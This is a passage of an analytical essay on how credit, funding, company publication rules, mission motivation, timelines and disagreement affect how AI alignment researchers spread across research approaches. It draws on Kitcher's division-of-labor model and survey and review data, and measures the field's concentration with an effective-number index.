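A 2% share is enough to put everyone on crystallography, because so many people receive it. If 100 crystallographers succeed, together they get 2.98 times the credit of a lone winner. In Kitcher's lottery, the first chemist to switch to model-building had about 2.9 times each crystallographer's chance of winning the prize, so the extra credit cancels her advantage. In a community of 1,000, the share would have to be nearly 3%.

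This result depends on total credit growing with the number of people who work on an approach. If the winner's colleagues instead took their shares from her credit, the average crystallographer would expect the same credit as in Kitcher's lottery, and the split would stay at 66 to 34. To apply the result to alignment research, one therefore has to show that a popular approach brings its members more recognition in total, for instance because it has more readers, and not only that they share credit.

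Rewards given before anyone succeeds have a similar effect. Suppose anyone who uses crystallography gets a benefit worth 1% of the prize, such as a better chance of a job, whether or not the method works. All 100 chemists would then stay on crystallography, even if the prize went to a single winner.

### What earns recognition

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article based largely on interviews, gives the most detailed account of how alignment researchers gain standing. It is about the field's isolation from academia, not about credit, and the people it quotes are not a representative sample. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the field's largest funders.

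Conference papers count for less in alignment research than in most of computer science. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, says people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand. If a researcher's standing depends on attention on Twitter, she has less reason to submit to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, objects to the delay, since even the fastest conferences take about three months.

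Some researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum is more selective. To become a member, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the site's suggested route is to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. A post can help its author qualify even if it isn't the first on its subject.

Personal connections matter in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told the publication Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. A few donors provide much of the field's money. Coefficient Giving alone had awarded more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. The same circle of donors funds training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors.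 Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years.

None of these rewards goes automatically to whoever was first. An employer or funder can support several people working on the same approach, and may prefer applicants whose work is easy to judge because it resembles work that has already succeeded. In a 2024 paper, the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described the attraction of their subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Researchers can get these benefits by joining an approach, even if it hasn't yet succeeded.

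That supports the claim that credit is diffuse, but it doesn't establish how large s is. Employers and funders could still give most of their attention to people with original results. Measuring s would require comparing applicants who did similar work but finished it at different times, and no such comparison seems to exist for alignment.

AI companies often publish reports with dozens of authors, but a long author list is weaker evidence of widely shared credit than it seems, because readers still have to decide how much credit each name deserves. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (Handfield and Zollman, 2025) treats an author list as a compressed and incomplete record of who did what. Some fields put the main contributor first, while others use alphabetical order or put the senior researcher last. When the order reveals little about contributions, readers may out of habit give too much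 credit to the most eminent author, or to the first one even if they know that the list is alphabetical.

Handfield and Zollman model papers with two authors, so their results may not apply to a report with 50. But the habits they describe would give a few well-known people most of the credit for a long report, despite its long author list. Readers may also credit the company as a whole. The company would then resemble one of Kitcher's laboratory heads, in that it might want to be first and could move a whole team to a neglected approach, even if nobody on the team had a personal reason to switch.

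### Work that stays inside companies

A researcher can't win public credit for a result her employer won't let her publish. Transformer reports that in about 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He says this affected which projects people took on, since there was little point in spending months on work they might not be able to release.

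He is one anonymous source describing one company. The companies do release a good deal of safety research, often for free, and outsiders can't count what they hold back. But if his description is accurate, staff have a reason to choose projects that will pass review. Safe, uncontroversial topics could then attract too many people, whether or not credit goes to whoever is first.

Unpublished work also hides how crowded an approach is. Suppose 40 of the 100 chemists work on crystallography inside a company that keeps the project secret, and the other 60, unaware of the project, compete for the prize in Kitcher's lottery. Of the 60, 44 choose crystallography and 16 choose model-building, as they would if they were the whole field. With the company's 40, that makes 84 crystallographers and 16 model-builders, and the community's chance of success is 0.658. If the 60 had known about the project,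 34 of them would have chosen model-building, and the chance would have been 0.727.

In that example, everyone wants to be first and the prize goes to a single winner. The incentive still works badly because people can't tell where the crowd is, so they can't avoid it. Alignment researchers outside the companies may have the same problem even where credit isn't diffuse. They could learn something about the companies' work from job advertisements and from friends who work there. Transformer describes a field with many such friendships, but researchers without them would know less.

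Bright and Heesen, in *To Be Scientific Is To Be Communist*, draw a sharper line between commercial and academic research. They tentatively propose that a norm of sharing work widely, so that others can examine it, makes the work scientific. "Communist" is Merton's word for the custom that scientific findings belong to the community. By that standard, a safety result that never leaves a company is not part of science, however good it is. Whether or not that standard is right, other researchers can't credit a result they have never heard of, or avoid repeating it.

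### Whether a forum post establishes priority

Publishing informally could make priority easier to claim. A forum post is dated, public, and available months before a conference paper would be. Scientists have long wanted a way to establish priority early. In 1610, Galileo announced an observation of Saturn as an anagram so that he could prove he had made it without revealing to his rivals what he had seen. A forum post also proves the date, but it reveals the idea.

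But a date secures credit only if people know about it. Rubin and Schneider describe the case of James Sakoda, who invented a computer model of how segregation arises. The model came from his dissertation of about twenty years earlier, and he published it one issue before Thomas Schelling's model appeared in the same journal. Schelling's model was a special case of one of Sakoda's. Schelling then wrote a book that let ordinary readers try the model on a table-top. People heard about the idea from him, so it became known as the Schelling model.

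Later researchers may know who was first and still use the more familiar name. Biologists call the difference between proximate causes (how a trait works) and ultimate causes (why it evolved) "Mayr's distinction", after Ernst Mayr, who wrote about it in the 1960s. One article traces the distinction to a 1930s paper but still calls it Mayr's.

An alignment researcher who posts an idea on LessWrong faces the same risk, because the people who later publish on it may never look there. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has written that some of the site's claims lead established academics to conclude that its users are overconfident. Academics who think so are unlikely to search it for earlier work. Krueger has also listed the reasons alignment researchers outside universities give for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. Some say they are too busy or don't know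 how to write such papers, and some say they already work with everyone they want to talk to.

Neglect in the other direction is just as likely. According to Transformer, researchers in natural-language processing have expressed frustration that newcomers to interpretability don't engage much with academic venues, and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. If the newcomers' readers don't know the earlier papers either, the newcomers may still get credit for the rediscovery. The priority rule then does nothing to discourage them from repeating the work, because each community credits whoever it hears from first.

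These complaints don't establish who lost credit for any particular result. One could compare pairs of nearly simultaneous alignment results, ideally with one released as a post and the other as a conference paper. Counting how often later papers cited each would help show whether the earlier date or the more formal release made the greater difference. Without such a count, the safest conclusion is that a post can establish priority among its readers, but its value elsewhere is uncertain.

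### How connections affect the choice of approach

When credit depends on who hears about a result, researchers may choose approaches according to how well people like themselves have done with them. Rubin and Schneider added this behaviour to their simulation of a network of 100 scientists, 10% of whom belonged to one social group. Scientists often preferred to form links with members of their own group. The community could work on two research programmes, and the best split was 70 to 30.

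The simulated community started with the best split of scientists between programmes. As older scientists retired, each newcomer compared the programmes by their chances of success and by how often members of her own group had recently won credit in them. The community quickly moved away from the best split, whether the preference for one's own group was strong or weak. Each group tended to gather in the programme where its members had been winning credit.

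Something similar could happen in alignment research between members of the LessWrong community and outsiders. A newcomer from a computer science department might see that academics get little recognition for work on an approach that the forum's regulars dominate, and choose another one. A newcomer from a training programme such as MATS would have the opposite experience. Both would be responding to credit rather than to how many people an approach needs.

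The simulation is limited evidence here. Rubin and Schneider had groups such as ethnic minorities in mind, and they report only how far the community moved from the best split, so the stronger programme could have had too few people or too many. If two communities prefer different approaches, the boundary between them may even keep a neglected approach going. From the importance of connections in alignment, we can therefore infer that credit is a poor guide to where more people would be useful, but not that connections cause herding.

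### Why researchers share unfinished work

Alignment researchers habitually post early results, which seems to suggest that they don't care much about being first. A competitive scientist would seem to do better by hiding a partial result until she had solved the whole problem. Strevens has argued that credit gives scientists this reason to keep their work secret before a discovery, and that they need something like a social contract to overcome it.

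In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Heesen (2017) argues that even scientists who care only about credit will often share their results. In his model, several scientists work through the same stages of a project in the same order. Whoever finishes a stage can publish it and take the credit, or keep it secret and start the next stage with a lead. Heesen proves that they will all publish each stage as soon as they finish it if credit is proportional to the stage's difficulty, or if earlier stages earn more than their proportional share.

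The proof fails when the last stage earns too much credit. Heesen gives an example with two equally able scientists and two stages, where each stage is worth 16 units of credit and the second takes a third as long as the first. If both scientists publish each stage as they finish it, each can expect 16 units. If only one keeps the first stage secret, she can expect 17 and her rival 15. Both therefore choose secrecy, but neither gains when both do it.

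Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) show in *Re-incentivizing Discovery* that credit doesn't have to match difficulty exactly. When the stages come in a fixed order, immediate sharing can be stable even if an earlier stage earns less credit per unit of difficulty than a later one. The size of the allowable gap depends on how much abler the best researcher is than the others. With two equally able researchers, the earlier stage can earn as little as half as much credit per unit of difficulty as the later one.

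Early posting doesn't show that alignment researchers are indifferent to credit. If readers of LessWrong give credit for a short note, a competitive researcher should post it before somebody else does. Heesen admits that his argument gives no reason to share work too small to earn any credit, and he suggests rewarding smaller publications, which alignment forums already do to some extent. But if employers and academics reserve their credit for the finished paper, the last stage earns too much of it, and an ambitious researcher should wait until the paper is done. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser before building one, and they seem to have lost the race to build it partly because their paper encouraged other teams.

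Getting researchers to share their work also does not spread them across different approaches. In the model used by Banerjee and colleagues, researchers who share everything immediately end up working on the same part of the project at the same time. This does no harm in the model, because the project needs every part and each additional researcher speeds up the work as much as the one before. In alignment, however, some approaches may never work, and each additional researcher on an approach probably adds less. Even if the field rewarded openness enough that everyone shared their work, nearly all of them could still be working on one approach.

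### When early publication drives people away

Sharing can even delay a solution if it leads people to give up. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, let each scientist decide whether to enter a race or keep to her usual work. Her expected gain from entering is

(V − xd)h/H − F.

V is the reward for being first and d is the difficulty of the problem. h is a researcher's scientific capital, which includes her ability, money and equipment, and H is the combined capital of everyone in the race. x is what each unit of capital could earn elsewhere per unit of time, and F is the cost of getting started. Her gain falls as H rises, so each additional competitor makes the race less attractive, especially to someone with little capital.

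In their example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, want to know how a bacterium from wild birds began to infect domestic ones. The work has two stages, genome sequencing and then molecular biology. Daniela has 10 units of capital and Elton has 6. The second stage is worth 30, has a difficulty of 15 and costs 6 to start, and x is 1. If both work on it, Elton's expected gain is 15 × 6/16 − 6, or about −0.4, so he stays out, while Daniela expects to gain whether or not he joins.

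If the two scientists can publish the first stage separately, both work on it, and then Elton leaves. If only the full solution earns credit, both work to the end. They then have to repeat each other's first stage, but they finish in 2.31 units of time on average, compared with 2.44 when they share (calculated from the example's figures). Sharing is slower because losing Elton adds slightly more time than sharing the first stage saves.

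Bergstrom and colleagues calculate that society is also better off without sharing in this case, with welfare of 55.28 rather than 51.03. Their inputs don't seem to support that comparison. Finishing earlier adds only about 1 unit to society's welfare, while starting Elton on the second stage subtracts 6, before counting the other work he gives up. With the other inputs unchanged, the solution would have to be about nine times as valuable for the earlier finish to make up for both losses. The example is therefore better support for the claim that sharing can slow a solution than for the claim that secrecy is good for society. Bergstrom and colleagues also cite a field experiment in computational biology in which more people took part when contestants did not disclose partial solutions.

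Alignment researchers who post early might discourage others in the same way. The first demonstration of an effect is often quick to produce and widely read, while carefully testing when the effect holds takes longer and attracts fewer readers. Once someone has posted the demonstration, a researcher with little computing power may see no reason to compete to do the remaining work. Too few people could end up working on this harder stage, even though everyone knows what it is.

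Elton's departure isn't necessarily a loss for the division of labor, because he returns to his usual work, which might be on something nobody else is doing. If rewards in alignment went mainly to whoever finished first, the companies' advantages in money and model access would push outsiders toward problems that require neither. But Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the most advanced models, and that some find their work less relevant without that access. That suggests they want to join the strongest competitors rather than avoid them.

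### The case that alignment has ordinary races

Much alignment research is machine-learning research done by people who need publications for a doctorate or an academic job, so not all of the field should be judged by the habits of LessWrong. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, with no shortage of students. These students face much the same judges as other machine-learning students and have the same reasons to publish first.

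Machine-learning researchers seem to care about being first. According to Transformer, they moved from journals to preprints partly to reduce the chance that another team would scoop them. Experiments in the field are quick and competition is fierce. Preprints are therefore weak evidence that credit is diffuse, since a researcher may release work informally because she is in a race. The same is true of some forum posts, although Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says people who expect human-level AI within two years post informally because they don't think they have time to write papers.

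Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how much they fear being scooped, but no one seems to have surveyed alignment researchers about this. The closest available evidence is what machine-learning researchers say about preprints, which applies most clearly to alignment researchers who publish at the same conferences.

Even for them, races to publish may do little to spread people across approaches. A student who fears that another team will finish her experiment first doesn't have to abandon interpretability. She can be the first to apply the same method to a different model, or to try a slightly different method. Each paper has its own small claim to priority, so every newcomer who finds a new variation on a popular approach can earn separate credit. A popular approach also has more readers who might cite her. This competition usefully prevents people from repeating the same experiment,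 but the total credit for an approach can still grow with the number of people working on it.

Kitcher's chemists could recognise the right structure when somebody found it, but alignment as a whole has no comparable result. If an advanced AI system behaves well, people may disagree for years about whether interpretability, better supervision or luck was the cause. A researcher can't expect to win a prize for making the successful approach work if nobody will be able to identify that approach, so she will focus more on the recognition she can get along the way.

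### Where the incentive is present and where it is missing

Competition for credit probably works best on narrow problems with a recognisable solution. When a team publishes a defence against attempts to misuse a model, for example, other researchers can see whether somebody has broken it, and the first to do so has a clear claim to the credit. The first to prove a stated conjecture should have an equally clear claim. A researcher who knows that several strong teams are working on such a problem has good reason to choose another. The incentive should be strongest for academic researchers and students, who have the most to gain from winning.

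The priority rule's incentive to diversify is weaker when researchers choose between whole approaches. The evidence there favours the claim that credit is diffuse, because jobs, mentors and readers are available to many people on a popular approach before anyone knows whether it works. In the extended lottery, recognition worth only a few per cent of the winner's credit could be enough to keep them all there, so the claim doesn't require credit to be shared generously. That calculation leaves out any loss of attention as more people join an approach, and nobody has measured either effect in alignment.

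Company researchers who can't be sure of publishing have the least reason to leave a crowded approach for public credit. Their managers decide much of what they work on, and they can be promoted for work that is useful to the company even if another company did it first. A company that wants to be known for a discovery may itself compete for priority, but its rivals can't respond to a project they don't know about.

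Independent researchers and non-profit organisations depend heavily on a small number of funders. A funder who asks whether anyone else is already doing the proposed work creates much the same incentive as the priority rule, since each applicant then has a smaller chance of a grant in a crowded approach. That incentive is missing when a funder mainly asks whether the work belongs to a promising approach, because applicants can then all choose the most promising one without reducing each other's chances until the money runs out.

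## Judging what mission-motivated researchers will choose

People who care more about seeing alignment solved than about solving it themselves have little reason to avoid a crowded approach for the sake of credit. Some may work on whichever approach seems most likely to succeed, while others may work where one more researcher would add most to the chance that somebody succeeds. In the example of 100 chemists, a community of the first kind puts everyone on crystallography and has a 0.497 chance of finding the molecule's structure. A community of the second kind can reach the best split, 55 to 45, which has a 0.736 chance. Competition for a prize gave 0.727, so mission-motivated researchers can divide the work slightly better than researchers seeking credit or much worse, depending on how they choose an approach.

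### Wanting to be right and wanting the problem solved

A scientist who wants the whole community to reach the truth has what Kitcher calls an impersonal aim. In a footnote, he calls scientists "altruistically rational" if they will serve that aim by working on a theory they consider inferior.

An impersonal aim doesn't by itself make someone the second kind of person. A researcher who cares only about whether alignment gets solved may ask which approach is most likely to solve it and join that one. Kitcher's high-minded chemists ask the same question, and like them, she will end up on the same approach as everyone else who asks it. We can therefore predict little about how a field's members will divide themselves among approaches from knowing that they care about the mission.

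The community benefits even if only some of the chemists ask the second question. Suppose 80 of them choose crystallography because it is the favourite, and the other 20 choose the approach to which they would add most. All 20 will build models, and the community's chance of success will be 0.680, which achieves about three quarters of the possible gain over herding.

These 20 people will also take up work that prize seekers avoid. When model-building had a ceiling of only 0.05, no prize seeker would choose it, although the best split gave it 27 people. Chemists who went where they added most would fill those 27 places. They can also start an approach that needs a critical mass. In the example where each method needs 30 people to reach its ceiling, no prize seeker would leave the crowded method on their own. Someone who cares only about the common chance of success would leave to add 0.1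 percentage points, and the next person would add more. But she would first have to recognise that her present work adds nothing, which few people would readily believe.

Some readers of Kitcher think he is too pessimistic about scientists who only want the truth. They argue that if the evidence favors one theory over another by 0.51 to 0.49, a sensible chemist might suspend judgement and explore both, or might prefer the neglected theory because more remains to be discovered there. In their view, if it makes sense to work on an unlikely theory for a prize, it makes as much sense to do so for knowledge.

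Suspending judgement is harder to defend when the evidence is more one-sided, and Kitcher's argument also covers theories that everyone agrees are inferior. The point about neglected theories is stronger. If the chemist wants to make a discovery herself, her chance of doing so shrinks as colleagues join her, as in the prize lottery. A hundred chemists like her would split 66 to 34 even without a prize. Curiosity can therefore divide researchers among theories as credit does, at least when they want to make the discovery themselves.

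### Knowing where others are, and not moving all at once

To find where she would add most, a researcher has to know the gap between each approach's current chance of success and its ceiling. Under the simpler return function with k = 0.05, each new person closes about 5% of that gap. When all 100 chemists use crystallography, the gap is about 0.003 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building. At the best split, it is about 0.032 for both. Knowing how many people work on each approach isn't enough, because an approach with no prospects has no gap to close even if nobody works on it. She also needs a fair view of the whole field, since the simulated scientists who saw only nearby colleagues crowded into the easier project even though they were trying to add as much as possible.

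People with accurate information can still choose badly if they all act on it at once. Suppose all 100 chemists see that everyone is working on crystallography, and each works out that she would add far more by building models. If they all switch on the same day, nobody is left on crystallography, and the chance of success falls from 0.497 to 0.298. The next day they all see that everyone is building models, and they switch back. Prize seekers would make the same mistake, because each would expect to be the only one switching.

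The problem disappears if the chemists decide in turn. After 45 have left one at a time, the next sees nothing to gain from leaving. Moving in small groups works almost as well. If ten chemists move at a time, the community ends up alternating between 60–40 and 50–50, with a chance of success of at least 0.734. If everyone has to choose at once, each could choose model-building at random with a probability of 45%. The average chance of success would again be 0.734, but the chemists would have to agree on the target beforehand.

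In *Doing good together*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that doing the most good often requires individuals to coordinate deliberately, but rejects the claim that it requires treating groups as agents in their own right. The chemists fit her view, since each can reason as an individual provided that they have some way to avoid all moving together.

A research field is unlikely to change approach suddenly, because its researchers have jobs, students and unfinished projects. Overshooting is more plausible among newcomers. If a training programme gives a large class the same list of neglected approaches, they may all choose the first one.

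### What career advisers recommend

Many alignment researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good. Its usual advice is to consider how neglected a problem is, because an extra person tends to add more where few are working. This advice resembles the second person's question, but advisers mostly use it to compare alignment with other causes.

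80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that helped to start the movement, calls the field highly neglected in its guide *AI safety technical research*, citing an estimate that about 300 people worked in it in 2022. For particular roles, the guide says that a person's impact probably depends mainly on how well the role suits them. *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical research*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues from the small size of the whole field. It advises picking the most important thing unless differences in personal fit outweigh the differences in importance. That is reasonable advice for one person choosing a cause that few others will choose, but if everyone in a field used it to choose an approach, people with similar skills would all choose the same one.

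Personal fit spreads people across approaches only if they are good at different things. An example in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* shows how it can send too many people into the same role. A community needs one person to do research and one to do outreach, and a second person in either role adds nothing. Carlie would produce 2 units of value in research or 7 in outreach, while Dave would produce 1 or 4. If both choose the job that suits them best, both do outreach and the total is 7. The best arrangement puts Carlie on outreach and Dave on research, for a total of 8, even though Dave is better at outreach and Carlie is the better researcher. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* recommends that people work where they have the greatest comparative advantage relative to the community.

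80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* comes closest to the advice the second person needs. It warns against "single-player" thinking, in which someone works out the best action assuming everyone else will carry on as before. The 100 chemists who all moved on the same day made this mistake. The article recommends a "portfolio approach", in which each person considers how people would best be spread across the available roles and tries to move the community towards that. It also points out that when everyone has to switch together, each person needs to know that the others will.

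So at least some of the movement's advice addresses the division of labor directly. Applying the portfolio approach to alignment requires knowing how researchers and money are divided between research approaches, and what the ideal division would be. An individual can't easily collect these figures. In a comment on *My overview of the AI alignment landscape*, a reader asked for both the current and ideal divisions between the approaches it described.

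### What alignment researchers find promising

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports how alignment researchers judged the field's approaches. AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, recruited about 125 respondents in 2024, mainly through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. They were less enthusiastic about proposals to have AI systems do much of the alignment work, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work.

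The same researchers generally did not think that the field's current work covered the plausible approaches well, or that it was on track to solve alignment. They apparently saw that the field was neglecting some approaches and still preferred the popular ones, as one would expect of people who ask which approach is most likely to succeed. But the survey asked how promising each approach was, and a researcher can rate interpretability highly while believing that an additional person would contribute more elsewhere. The *Expert Survey* of 105 research areas has the same limitation, because its scores did not account for how many people were already working on each area.

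AE Studio suspects that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. This is a guess about their reasons, and AE Studio has an interest in making it because it deliberately pursues neglected approaches. Still, that policy shows that at least one organisation in the field asks something like the second question.

The respondents' other answers fit the claim that a mission motivates them. They scored high on compassion and were unusually willing to wait for a larger reward. But these are traits, not reasons for choosing a project, and volunteers from two forums may not represent the field. Alignment jobs can also pay well. 80,000 Hours says even small safety organisations and non-profits offer competitive wages to attract talented people, so some researchers could be motivated by the mission, the money and the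 interesting work at once.

Researchers seem to have a fairly good idea of which approaches their colleagues favor. The respondents predicted the field's overall ranking of approaches quite accurately. They were less accurate about other opinions, and CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports that people have very different intuitions about where the community stands. Even a researcher who knew exactly which approaches were popular would not know how many people were working on each, and she needs to know that to find where she would add most.

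### Whether short timelines justify joining the favourite

Many people in the field think they may have only a few years before AI systems become powerful enough to transform the world. If this expected time, often called their "timeline", is short, everyone joining the favourite approach may be the correct choice rather than herding, as it was for the chemists when they had only a tenth of the full period.

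The conclusion changes a lot if the chemists don't know how long they have. Suppose they are equally likely to have the full period or only a tenth of it, and nobody can change methods later. The best split is then 59 to 41, barely different from 55 to 45. Even if they are 90% sure that time is short, about 25 of them should build models, because putting everyone on crystallography would do a lot of harm if they had the full period, and dividing them does little harm if they don't.

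An alternative that is too slow to produce anything before an early deadline should get fewer people, but still some. If the odds are again even and the model-building programme is useless unless the chemists have the full period, the best split is 66 to 34.

Being able to change methods later matters more than the exact odds of each method succeeding. If researchers could switch easily, they could all start on the most promising method and some could leave later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that alignment work aimed at short timelines builds a community of researchers who could turn to other problems if they have longer, but that some work that would help on long timelines has to begin now.

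The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, thinks the field may be neglecting that kind of work. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years, so a project that takes five years to pay off loses only about a fifth of its expected value. Founding a new research field or doing foundational research can take at least that long. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk are betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against one, but he admits that it is hard to know what everyone is doing.

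A commenter on Ord's essay argues that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The commenter puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years at 50%, which would halve the expected value of a five-year project that has to finish before that happens. The commenter also thinks that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if there turns out to be more time, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if there isn't. The disagreement is partly about when automation will arrive and partly about how useful work aimed at one timeline would be on the other.

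Forethought concludes that some people should favour work for short AI timelines and others work for longer ones. By its estimate, a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027. A researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if automation came in 2035 would therefore have to reduce it by about 1.5 points if it came in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably do more good by focusing on somewhat longer timelines, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well. Forethought calls the note rough and has limited confidence in its conclusions. If it is right, researchers could reasonably favour work for short timelines as long as funders were preparing for longer ones.

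Short timelines probably don't fully explain researchers' preferences. Most respondents to AE Studio's survey did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, yet they still ranked theory last. Their timelines may have shortened since then. 80,000 Hours also disagrees that everyone should hurry. Its guide says that the choice to do a doctorate, which takes four to six years, shouldn't depend much on timelines, because personal fit usually matters more than the delay and students can do useful work along the way.

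The survey also found that respondents wrongly thought most of their colleagues expected such a system within five years. Someone who moved her own estimate towards what she thought her colleagues believed would have shortened it without good reason. If a field comes to expect short timelines this way, its members may all join the favourite because of an error they copied from each other. The commenter on Ord's essay tries to prevent this by stating probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone.

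### Disagreement, investment and stubbornness

Kitcher thought several other traits might bring a community closer to the best split, including perseverance, personal investment, loyalty to people or countries, and devotion to a political cause. One can add disagreement about which approach is best to this list.

Disagreement is the easiest of these to see in alignment. 80,000 Hours says that people in the field strongly disagree about what will work, and that whatever a researcher does, she will probably find someone who considers it useless. Some think that a colleague's approach increases the risk. Disagreement can spread people out even if they all join whatever they consider most likely to succeed. If one chemist in five believes that model-building is the better method, the community splits 80 to 20 and has the same 0.680 chance of success as it did when 20 people chose deliberately.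 But the split depends on people's opinions, so an approach that nobody believes in gets no researchers.

Deferring to colleagues would reduce this benefit. 80,000 Hours gives an example in which you value one option at 10 units and another at 11, while others in your community value them at 30 and 10. It recommends the first option, partly because the others' opinion is evidence that you have underestimated it. This is sensible when one person's action could harm everyone, since otherwise the least cautious person decides for the whole group. But the same rule would require a researcher to abandon an unpopular approach that she slightly preferred. The article also advises people to spread out more, and she could not follow both recommendations.

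Personal investment also affects which topics researchers choose. 80,000 Hours warns that doctoral students can easily become tied to a topic they aren't confident in. Years of training keep people on crowded approaches as well as neglected ones, so investment tends to preserve whatever division a field already has. One advantage is that it makes a sudden rush from one approach to another unlikely. Loyalty to a company, a university department or LessWrong probably has much the same effect. National loyalties and political causes are harder to detect in choices between technical approaches.

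Stubbornness is hard to recognise from outside. Someone who works on alignment theory while most colleagues prefer interpretability may be refusing to give up a favourite idea, or may have concluded that one more person would add most there. Either motive helps keep the approach going. The difference would show if theory became crowded, because someone who chose it for the second reason would then have a reason to leave.

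## Measuring how concentrated alignment research is

Whatever moves alignment researchers, the result should be visible in how they divide themselves among approaches. A convenient way to measure this is the effective number of approaches. Take each approach's share s of the researchers, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total:

effective number = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

The effective number is 5 if five approaches each have a fifth of the researchers, and close to 1 if nearly everyone works on one of the five. Economists use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

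In the molecule example, the best split was 55 to 45. The squares of 0.55 and 0.45 add up to 0.505, so the effective number is 1/0.505, or 1.98. The 66–34 split that competition for the prize produced has an effective number of 1.81. If everyone chose the same approach, the effective number would be 1.

A higher effective number isn't always better. When the 100 chemists had only a tenth of the time, the best split put all of them on crystallography. When model-building had a ceiling of only 0.05, the best split was 73 to 27, which has an effective number of 1.65. The measure also doesn't show which approach has more people. With the original ceilings, switching to 34 crystallographers and 66 model-builders would leave the effective number at 1.81 but lower the chance of finding the structure from 0.727 to 0.698.

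### Where to draw the lines between approaches

The most detailed recent count is in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to November 2025. Arb Research, a research consultancy, collected about 3,300 links to papers and posts, kept roughly 800 and sorted most of them into 74 research agendas under seven headings. The totals below are sums of the outputs the review lists for each agenda.

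| Heading | Listed outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box methods (training, monitoring and restraining models without looking inside them) | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of many AIs and people | 62 | 8% |
| Having AI systems solve alignment | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

The effective number of approaches is 4.5 if each heading counts as one approach and about 42 if each of the 74 agendas does. Other choices are equally defensible. Leaving out evaluations, because they measure a model's behaviour and don't change it, gives 3.5. Merging them with the black-box methods, because both mostly work from outside the model, gives 2.8.

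These figures depend on how research is grouped into agendas, so none of them is definitive. In its *Methodology*, Arb says an agenda may rest on similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". This year it also changed its main division from control versus understanding to black-box versus white-box, where white-box work looks inside the model. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, puts training on human feedback and training on a written constitution under one heading, while Arb separates them. The boundary of the field is also unclear, and CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* calls the term "AI safety" a fuzzy catch-all.

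A measure of how diversified a field is should count work that would succeed or fail together as one approach. Suppose the 66 crystallographers form three equal groups that use slightly different cameras. Counting each group separately raises the effective number from 1.81 to 3.83, but the community is no better protected if crystallography fails. Some of Arb's agendas overlap in this way. One paper on crosscoders, a tool for comparing two versions of a model, appears under both "sparse coding" and "model diffing", and anything that discredited the tool would hurt both. The figure of 42 is therefore almost certainly too high for this purpose.

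### Counting papers, people or money

Arb also estimates how many people work on many of its agendas, and these estimates can rank agendas very differently from output counts. It estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model by training it towards better outputs. Much of this work happens in the teams that prepare companies' products, and the two entries named for it list only 18 outputs. Sparse coding, a branch of interpretability, has more than twice as many outputs (44) but at most a fifth as many people (50 to 100).

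Arb gives staff estimates for 17 of the black-box agendas, counting iterative alignment as one. With the midpoint of each range, or the minimum where Arb gives only that, the effective number of agendas among these 17 is 4.3 by people and 12 by outputs. The ranges are wide, such as 5 to 50 people for AI control, but most of the gap between 4.3 and 12 comes from the 500 people on iterative alignment.

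It is debatable whether those 500 people count as alignment researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that all of technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, yet the 17 agendas alone add up to about 1,100. Some people may belong to several agendas, and a commenter on the *Growth Analysis* thinks it misses dozens of organisations, but the two sources probably also differ in whom they count as part of the field.

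Counts of papers have the same problem. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one person's history of the field up to June 2026, tracks attention to each approach by searching preprints. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Papers on interpretability, narrowly defined, rose from 69 to 657. If these were the only two approaches, their effective number in 2025 would be 1.65. But the *Genealogy* attributes the growth in the first group to the method becoming ordinary machine learning, and excluding those papers would remove the larger approach from the comparison.

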